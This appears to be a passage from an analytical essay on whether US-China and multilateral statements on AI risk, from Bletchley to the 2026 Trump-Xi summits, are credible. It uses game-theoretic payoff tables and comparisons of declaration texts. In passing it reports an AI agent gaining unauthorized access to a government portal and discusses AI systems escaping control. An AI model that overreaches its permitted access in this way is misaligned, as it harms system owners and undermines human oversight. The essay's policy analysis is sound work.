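A state might put the risks at 10% and 30% and the loss from an accident at 100. If its rival holds back, it gets 5 − 5 = 0 from holding back and 9 − 12 = −3 from racing. If its rival races, it gets 1 − 28 = −27 from holding back and 5 − 20 = −15 from racing. Holding back therefore leaves it 3 better off in the first case and 12 worse off in the second, so it should hold back only if it is at least 12/15, or 80%, sure that its rival will too.

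The risk in an all-out race is 20% in every row, so these states fear the race equally and differ only in whose AI they distrust. A state that distrusts both AIs equally becomes much more willing to hold back as its fear grows, but a state that thinks its own AI is perfectly safe never does. If its rival races, its gain from racing too rises from 5.6 to 20 as the harm from an accident rises from 10 to 100. It would still prefer joint restraint to an all-out race, but it would break a mere promise to hold back, so its rival would have to be able to enforce the agreement.

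Actual opinions fall in different parts of the table. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, belongs near the top. ABC7 Los Angeles quotes him as saying that developers are building a superhuman mind without understanding what it wants. That concern would apply equally in China, and he hopes Chinese researchers will reach the same conclusion. Amodei is closer to the middle, because he thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world but also that slowing down requires China's cooperation. Trump's remarks fit the bottom row or the first column, because he doubts that a disaster is likely. KPBS reports that Chinese leaders have warned about the risks posed by foreign entities with advanced AI, much as Americans fear China having it.

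Two governments can therefore both sincerely say they fear uncontrolled AI when each means the other's AI. This fear raises r as well as k, because each would feel safer if the other slowed down, no matter how well the other's systems behaved.

An accident might change these beliefs, but the direction would depend on whose system was involved. A government whose own system escaped would find it harder to believe that AI was safe in its hands. If it heard that a rival's system had escaped, it might conclude that the rival was careless and that it had better win the race itself. So a state that honestly reports its own failure could make the race worse, unless the other state can find out whether its systems fail in the same way. That is a good reason for the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which Bessent said he expected them to do.

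## Multilateral AI declarations, 2023 to 2026

Governments also make statements about AI in large groups. Since 2023 they have held one series of summits on AI in general, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and another on military AI, at The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña in Spain. The United States has promoted a separate declaration on military AI, and the UN General Assembly has adopted one AI resolution led by the United States and another led by China. None of these texts is legally binding, so a government that intends to ignore one loses little by signing it. Yet the United States, Britain and China have each refused to endorse at least one of them.

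### Who signed

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, all three joined a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants.

Declarations on military AI have divided the United States and China more than other AI declarations have. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, both countries endorsed the "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed the "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña in 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that China also stayed out of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, which Britain joined.

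| Text | Endorsements | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration on military AI, November 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| American-led UN resolution, March 2024 | No vote | Led it | Sponsored it | Did not object |
| Chinese-led UN resolution, July 2024 | No vote | Did not object | Did not object | Led it |
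| Seoul, military AI, 2024 | More than 60 states | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 60 | No | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, military AI, February 2026 | 45 states | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The figures for Paris and New Delhi include a few international organizations. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives the count for the Political Declaration, and *International Guidelines for Military AI* gives the count for Seoul. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending at A Coruña signed on the day. The list in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45.

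### What the signatories agreed to do

Other governments can most easily hold a signatory to a promise if the text specifies who must do what, under what conditions and by what date, and how anyone can check. The next table codes seven of the texts on these five points.

| Text | Actor | Act | Threshold | Date | Check | Key phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Governments, AI developers | Research and cooperation | "Frontier" models, loosely defined | Next meeting only | None | "identify, understand and as appropriate act" |
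| Political Declaration | States, senior officials, operators | Review, test, train, be able to switch off | "High-consequence" uses, undefined | None | A state's own defence staff | "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" |
| American-led UN resolution | States and others | Stop using some systems | Human rights law; "undue risks", undefined | None | None | "refrain from or cease the use" |
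| Chinese-led UN resolution | States, UN bodies | Aid, training, open markets | None | A report at the Assembly's 80th session | The report, on developing countries' difficulties | "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Paris | Signatories | Continue existing work | None | Future meetings only | None | "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" |
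| New Delhi | Participants | "Take note" of voluntary projects | None | None | None | "voluntary and non-binding framework" |
| A Coruña | States, named kinds of official | Legal reviews, training, audit trails | None | None | Voluntary exchanges and visits | "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" |

No text sets a deadline for an act of restraint or lets outsiders check whether a state has carried it out. The strongest verb is in the American-led UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which calls on states to stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. But each state decides for itself which risks are undue, and human rights law already bound states to the extent of their existing obligations. Both this resolution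 and the Assembly's Chinese-led one, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), cover only non-military AI.

The Political Declaration is more specific. One of its ten measures calls for military AI that a state's "relevant defense personnel" can audit. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that this isn't meant to let anyone outside the state's defence establishment do the auditing. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. A rival therefore learns from the measure only that the state claims it can inspect its own systems.

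The A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) is the only one of the seven to use the words "loss of control". It also warns that AI may advance faster than methods for testing it, and mentions artificial superintelligence. It recommends that states keep audit trails, report incidents and appoint an official such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", but gives no dates for these steps. It calls for visits to facilities only "where feasible and consistent with national security".

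The general summits moved in the opposite direction. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi contains a similar sentence, but replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "remains important". It never uses the words "risk", "safety" or "control", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft dated eight days before the summit began. That draft is almost identical to the final text, so any bargaining that weakened the wording took place earlier. Alternatively, the hosts may simply have wanted a declaration about economic development.

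The number of cautious words in these texts is a poor measure of how vague they are. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs ten times in the Political Declaration, nine times in the Bletchley text and seven times in the A Coruña text, but only twice in the New Delhi text and never in the Paris one. The New Delhi and Paris texts place so few demands on their signatories that there is little to qualify. Summaries can also lead readers to mistake recommendations for obligations. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of AI governance documents, says the declaration "requires" and "mandates" action by states, although the declaration's ten measures all use "should".

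### When nearly everyone signs

Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" the day before India released the signatures to the New Delhi declaration (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The United States still signed the declaration, which did not require it or China to change policy. China signed too, although it was "all but absent" from the summit, according to Time.

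Suppose 95% of cautious states and 90% of reckless ones would sign such a text, and half of all states are cautious. A signature then raises the chance that a state is cautious from 50% to only 51%. The number of signatures also adds little information, because governments don't all decide independently. The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists the European Union and all 27 of its members as signatories. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the member states' delegations unanimously approved endorsement four days before the summit began. Nearly half of the 60 signatures therefore came from one closely coordinated group.

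Governments can also sign the same words for opposite reasons. Both UN resolutions contain the phrase "non-discriminatory business environment", which China has an obvious interest in applying to American restrictions on trade and investment. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, the Chinese ambassador thanked the United States for its positive role in the negotiations but strongly criticized a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI. The United States could also apply the phrase to Chinese restrictions on foreign companies, so each government could support the wording without agreeing to change anything it was doing.

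Signing the A Coruña text could be more informative, since only about half of the attending countries signed it, but this depends on why the others did not. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reports that one reason was a fear of falling behind rivals. The list of signatories fits this explanation only loosely. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all border Russia and did not sign, but Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border it and did.

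### What a refusal reveals

If signing is costless, a government has no reason to refuse. A refusal therefore shows that the government saw some drawback to signing or some benefit in staying out. It may not want to keep the promise, or it may dislike another part of the text, distrust the host or want to please an ally.

In the earlier example, 10% of cautious states and 40% of reckless ones stayed silent about human control, so silence lowered the probability that a state was cautious from 50% to 20%. If 30% of both kinds would refuse a particular text for reasons unrelated to AI risk, and the rest behave as before, then 37% of cautious states and 58% of reckless ones refuse, and a refusal lowers that probability only to 39%. The more extra subjects a declaration includes, the less can be inferred about restraint from a refusal.

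**The United States.** Biden's administration endorsed the Hague, Bletchley and Seoul texts and led the Political Declaration. Trump's administration refused to sign the Paris statement three weeks after taking office. The Law Gazette reported that it gave no reasons, but the Independent's *UK and US refuse to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* reported that American officials had raised concerns about wording said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". The Paris statement called for almost no restraint, so the refusal provides little evidence of how the administration would treat a dangerous AI system.

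The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement but signed the New Delhi declaration. In the Paris statement, participants reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel, both agreed at the United Nations. The New Delhi declaration contains no such commitment and refers to "respecting national sovereignty". The administration's choices fit what Kratsios said about global governance. But Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that he also called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one, so opposing international oversight does not rule out an intention to control AI at home.

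**Britain.** The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris statement but refused to sign because the text was too weak. Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated this explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, writing that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

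Britain's later choices cast some doubt on its explanation for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. A year later it signed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about global governance and doesn't mention national security. A wish to stay close to the new American administration would explain both decisions, since the United States also refused to sign in Paris and signed in New Delhi. But Britain signed the A Coruña text without the United States, so that wish can't explain all its choices either. Britain's explanation was itself a costless statement, and Britain had a reason to call the Paris text too weak rather than say that its ally objected.

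China signed every general summit text in the first table but none of the military ones, although it had endorsed the Hague call. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a Chinese expert identified as Jin attributes the A Coruña refusal partly to doubts about vague principles such as "responsible use". Vagueness alone can't explain the refusal, because China signed the Paris and New Delhi texts, which are at least as vague. Jin also suspects the United States of using "the banner of rules" to contain its rivals. Loose wording is more dangerous in a military text if a rival can use its own interpretation to accuse others of a breach, as Kissinger hoped to do with the 1973 agreement.

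China and the United States both refused to sign the pledge at A Coruña, but not necessarily for the same reason. According to The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research said that some states were uneasy because the text was more concrete than before. Any such state must have expected some disadvantage from making a promise that nobody could enforce. RSIS mentions tension between the United States and Europe over Greenland, which could have led Washington to refuse a European host's text whatever it contained.

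The nuclear-armed states have been wary of making similar promises to the whole world about nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, even though the United States and China had affirmed human control of nuclear decisions to each other a year earlier. Three of them, Britain, France and Pakistan, did sign the A Coruña text, but it doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

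### How the rival explanations fare

The idea that loose wording hides disagreement has the most support. The New Delhi declaration attracted the most signatures and committed its signatories to the least, while the more concrete A Coruña text attracted fewer signatures than its predecessors. The Political Declaration may also have lost a clause as its group grew. The version that the State Department unveiled in February 2023 called for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. By November, when more than 30 states had endorsed the declaration, that clause was gone. The timing is consistent with new members wanting the clause removed, but doesn't prove that they did.

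The American-led UN resolution is the main exception, since it has the strongest verb but the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. This was probably possible because the resolution excludes military AI and lets each state judge its own systems. The Paris statement also doesn't fit the pattern well, since the United States and Britain didn't sign it despite its loose wording.

The difficulty of defining terms can't explain the missing dates. A government can appoint an official by a set date without an agreed test for deceptive AI, but the A Coruña text sets no deadline for doing so. The Chinese-led resolution did set a date for a report from the Secretary-General. The lack of technical standards may still explain why nobody defined "loss of control" or specified how much human judgement is "appropriate".

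The wish to leave room for surprises also explains little of the declarations' vagueness. The governments at Bletchley planned to meet again within a year, so they could have agreed on a precise rule and revised it then. The A Coruña drafters worried that AI would advance faster than testing, but they could have given each rule an expiry date.

If conflicting interests keep rivals from believing each other's precise statements, texts without China should be more precise. The Political Declaration and the A Coruña text are more concrete than the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which China signed. But the Political Declaration, whose members include many American allies, has no deadline and no outside inspection, so rivalry with China can't be the only cause of vagueness. The comparison also can't show whether China's presence makes texts vaguer or whether concrete texts keep China away.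 The explanation based on hidden disagreement predicts the same pattern, because states that think alike agree more easily.

At Bletchley, the governments warned plainly of catastrophe but promised only to act "as appropriate". We would expect this from leaders who want to avoid blame for breaking promises, because a warning doesn't commit them to anything. But the governments may also have agreed on the danger and disagreed about the remedy, which would produce the same text. To separate these explanations, we would need to know whether each government had a precise remedy in mind and kept it out of the declaration.

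The texts also cannot establish whether governments were vague in order to please several audiences. Kratsios's speech and the American signature could appeal to different audiences, but both were public. The idea that states hide their capabilities to deter rivals is even harder to test, because these declarations contain almost no claims about what any state's AI can do. The national security exceptions in the A Coruña text would suit a state that wanted to keep its rivals uncertain about its capabilities, but also one that only wanted to protect ordinary military secrets.

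## American and Chinese statements to each other, 2024 to 2026

The statements Washington and Beijing make to each other alone are shorter than the summit declarations but hardly more precise. If the declarations were vague because they had to satisfy dozens of governments, statements that have to satisfy only two should be much more precise.

### Geneva and Lima

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry department that handles North America led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as "a mismatch", with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

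The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China apparently saw them as part of a wider effort to steady relations, somewhat like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialized channel for managing risk. A government that values a meeting mainly for its effect on relations will attend regardless of its views on AI, so China's presence in Geneva was weak evidence that it feared losing control of the technology.

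Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the Geneva talks as modest. In August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met China's senior diplomat Wang Yi in Beijing. The Chinese press release indicated that a second round of AI talks would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). Anybody could check whether the two governments kept this small promise, and they didn't. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that they then went more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Asia Society reports that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration. But Trump took office nearly five months after the press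 release, so the change can't be the whole explanation.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government would have had a reason to refuse if it planned to let a computer launch nuclear weapons, or wanted its rival to fear that it might. For example, a state that expects a surprise attack on its leaders could want automatic retaliation as a deterrent. Few governments are likely to have such a plan. Suppose Washington thought there was a 5% chance that China had one, and a 50% chance that China would refuse if it did. The statement should then have lowered Washington's estimate to about 2.6%, which is a small change but concerns a very dangerous possibility.

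It's hard to say what either side did differently afterwards. Neither could see inside the other's command system, and a government that was already 95% sure of its rival had little reason to change its own forces.

### From Beijing to Manhattan

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman told a reporter who asked about AI that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on the subject (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He gave no date or agenda. The sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology in DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

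Almost any government would agree to hold talks at some unspecified time, so the agreement revealed little about how either side viewed the dangers of AI. But this time the two sides did meet, four months later. A promise to talk is self-committing when both sides expect to gain from the meeting. A speaker on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said the dialogue took place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

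Each side wanted to discuss the other's conduct. The American government planned to bring up AI-directed cyberattacks with China, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the Chinese had asked whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. His remark is one of the few signs that Beijing worries about accidents in American laboratories, but Beijing would also have called for stricter regulation if it only wanted to slow American companies down.

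On 20 September Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and his trade negotiator in Manhattan. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Greer said that controls on chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the talks, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen the issue. The Chinese didn't say that day whether they accepted Bessent's proposal.

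### Two versions of one agreement

Less than a week later, both governments announced that they had agreed to set up the channel. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. The table compares the Chinese wording, which China's State Council also published, with the American wording quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

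| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
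| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The sentences are so similar that the two sides almost certainly worked from a common draft. Publishing separately let each side keep its own name for the technology.

The two texts appear to cover the same systems, because Trump had announced on 22 September that his administration would use "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A later administration could still read the American text in that narrower sense, and the White House's channel might then cover none of the AI agents that were already causing incidents.

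The White House also said that the two countries had agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson says only that China respects the American choice. Beijing went on using "AI", so the White House seems to have reported a polite response as agreement.

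China may have done something similar. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump at their meeting that the two sides "can" together guard against the misuse of AI. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Wang Yi later said the presidents had agreed to prevent misuse jointly. Neither government included this agreement in what its list of results said about AI. Trump may have agreed at the meeting, but what both governments wrote deserves more weight than one government's account of what the other accepted.

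### A channel for undefined incidents

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's proposal had at least a rough threshold, national security, but the published sentences have none. ChinaTechNews mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal in June. If the portal had been Chinese, American officials could not have determined from either text whether to call Beijing.

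Both texts are much vaguer than the 1988 agreement on missile launches. Conflicting interests don't easily explain the difference, since neither country wants an accidental war. It seems more likely that the negotiators wanted a result in time for Xi's visit and left the rules for later. They also had no agreed scale of AI incidents to use. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports Bessent's suggestion that future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities.

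Even without rules, the American and Chinese governments will at least know whom to contact. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the summit mainly for working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

Agreeing to the channel revealed little about either government's intentions, because a state that planned to hack its rival and blame a runaway AI system would also have wanted a way to send that excuse. Notices sent through the channel could be more informative, depending on when they arrive.

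Suppose an American AI agent has broken into a Chinese network. Access to the network is worth nothing to Washington if the break-in was an accident, and 10 if it was espionage, as long as China doesn't notice. If China finds the intruder first, it retaliates and Washington loses 15, whether the break-in was accidental or deliberate. If Washington gives notice first, China closes the hole and believes the explanation, and Washington loses only 3, through embarrassment.

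| Chance that China finds the intruder by itself | After an accident, Washington | After espionage, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet |
| 20% to 52% | Gives notice | Keeps quiet |
| Above 52% | Gives notice | Gives notice |

At 35%, for example, keeping quiet about an accident means an expected loss of 0.35 × 15, or 5.25, which is worse than losing 3. A spy that keeps quiet expects to gain 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 15, or 1.25, so it has no reason to reveal the operation. In the middle row, a notice shows that the intrusion was an accident, because a spy would lose too much by telling the victim where to look. In the bottom row, both give notice, so the victim can't tell from a notice whether the intrusion was an accident.

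An early notice is therefore more believable than one that arrives when the victim is about to find the intruder anyway, and a short deadline for giving notice would help. Confidentiality might help too. If it cut the embarrassment from 3 to 1, Washington would report accidents whenever the chance of discovery was above about 7%. Neither September text includes a deadline or a confidentiality rule.

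### What counts as a major military action

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua in Global Times (2026). Mint reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders wanted regulations. The news aggregator BigGo Finance reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the presidents agreed on such guardrails but didn't go into what superintelligence means.

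Bessent made the more specific claim on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes three versions of it from the same interview, and they are quite different promises. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, the second is that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and the third is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

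| Case | Humans in any military decision | No autonomy in major actions | No major operation launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer orders a nuclear attack by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| In a war that a general has ordered, an AI agent decides to shut down a city's power | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |
| In the same war, drones choose their own targets | Forbidden | Depends on whether one strike is "major" | Allowed |
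| A ship's gun automatically shoots down a missile | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| An officer approves a machine's target after 20 seconds | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |

Both navies already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, so neither government can have meant the first version literally. If Xi agreed only to the third version, Washington learned almost nothing, because nearly any government would agree to it. Even a reckless government expects its leaders to decide whether to start a war.

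The second version could be informative if "major" covered single strikes or attacks on power grids. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. An army with that aim would have a reason to refuse such a limit. Liao also warned that without a clear list of decisions reserved for humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

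The Lima statement was narrower but stronger, because it required human control, whereas Bessent spoke only of humans being "involved". An officer who presses a button whenever a screen prompts him is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

VOA notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement. Xinhua's wording covers all AI, not only weapons, but Xinhua reports only what Xi thought the two countries should do, not an agreement between them.

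Suppose that a firm agreement would appear in at least one government's written account 60% of the time, and a loose exchange of views 5% of the time. An outsider who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower the chance of a firm agreement from 50% to about 30% when neither account mentions an understanding. Bessent's interview raises that chance only slightly. He called the understanding one of the trip's major achievements, but he had a reason to do so whether it was firm or loose. The White House had also just overstated what Xi had accepted on the name "super intelligence".

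Trump and Xi know more than outsiders because they know what they said to each other. In Katagiri and Min's study of the Berlin crisis, private statements conveyed information more precisely than public ones. But if an understanding exists only in the two presidents' memories, their armed forces cannot train on it and their successors may never hear of it.

### Chip rules three days earlier

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. Some of these companies had been renting computing power in data centres outside China. The department also increased its scrutiny of processor exports to several other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

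Washington had kept chip controls out of the talks on incidents. The two-issue models suggest that this separation should help if the two sides have similar interests in controlling AI and talking about control reveals little about who is ahead. Beijing's acceptance of the channel in September, without any concession on chips, offers a rough test. A government that wanted AI talks only to reopen the chip controls would have had a reason to stall. Acceptance was therefore some evidence that Beijing saw a use for the channel itself, but the evidence was weak because Beijing gave up little by agreeing and Xi wanted a successful state visit.

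In November, Xi spoke of human control in nearly the same words as in September, even though the chip rules had come out in between. This shows that a new quarrel over chips doesn't have to stop talk about control. But it doesn't make the statement more informative. If Xi would say that AI must stay under human control whether Washington tightened or relaxed its chip rules, he might also say it whether or not China meant to restrict its own systems.

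The wording didn't improve either. The published texts dropped the proposed threshold for the incident channel, and nobody defined "major". Separating the issues probably made an agreement possible, because Washington wouldn't discuss chips and Beijing might have insisted on them in a combined negotiation, but there is no sign that it made either side's statements about control more believable. Under the models, there is little reason to expect separation to make promises about weapons more believable, because the two sides' interests clash there.

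The separation was also less complete than the agenda suggested. China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue under the existing trade talks, with He Lifeng and Bessent in charge, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Mint reports that Bessent's department wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council. Bessent was therefore telling He Lifeng about shared dangers just after his staff had helped cut off Chinese companies' computing power.

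In his television interview, Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. But he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The new rule, like the earlier chip controls, is stronger evidence of Washington's wish to stay ahead than his remarks are, though it doesn't show that Washington would let machines decide whom to attack.

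Neither government seems to have relaxed its competitive policies in response to what the other said. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent promised that the chip restrictions would stay. China had ordered few of the H200 processors that Washington still allowed it to buy, and was building its own chip industry. The statements may have changed military plans or safety rules in ways that outsiders can't see, but by late November the visible result was a dialogue and an agreement to set up a channel.

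Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. They could use the meeting to put the military understanding in writing. Each side would learn almost nothing from a promise that no major operation will start without a human, since no government would object to it. They would learn more if the text promised that an officer will approve every attack on a power grid, because an army that wanted to leave such attacks to AI agents would have a reason to oppose including that promise.
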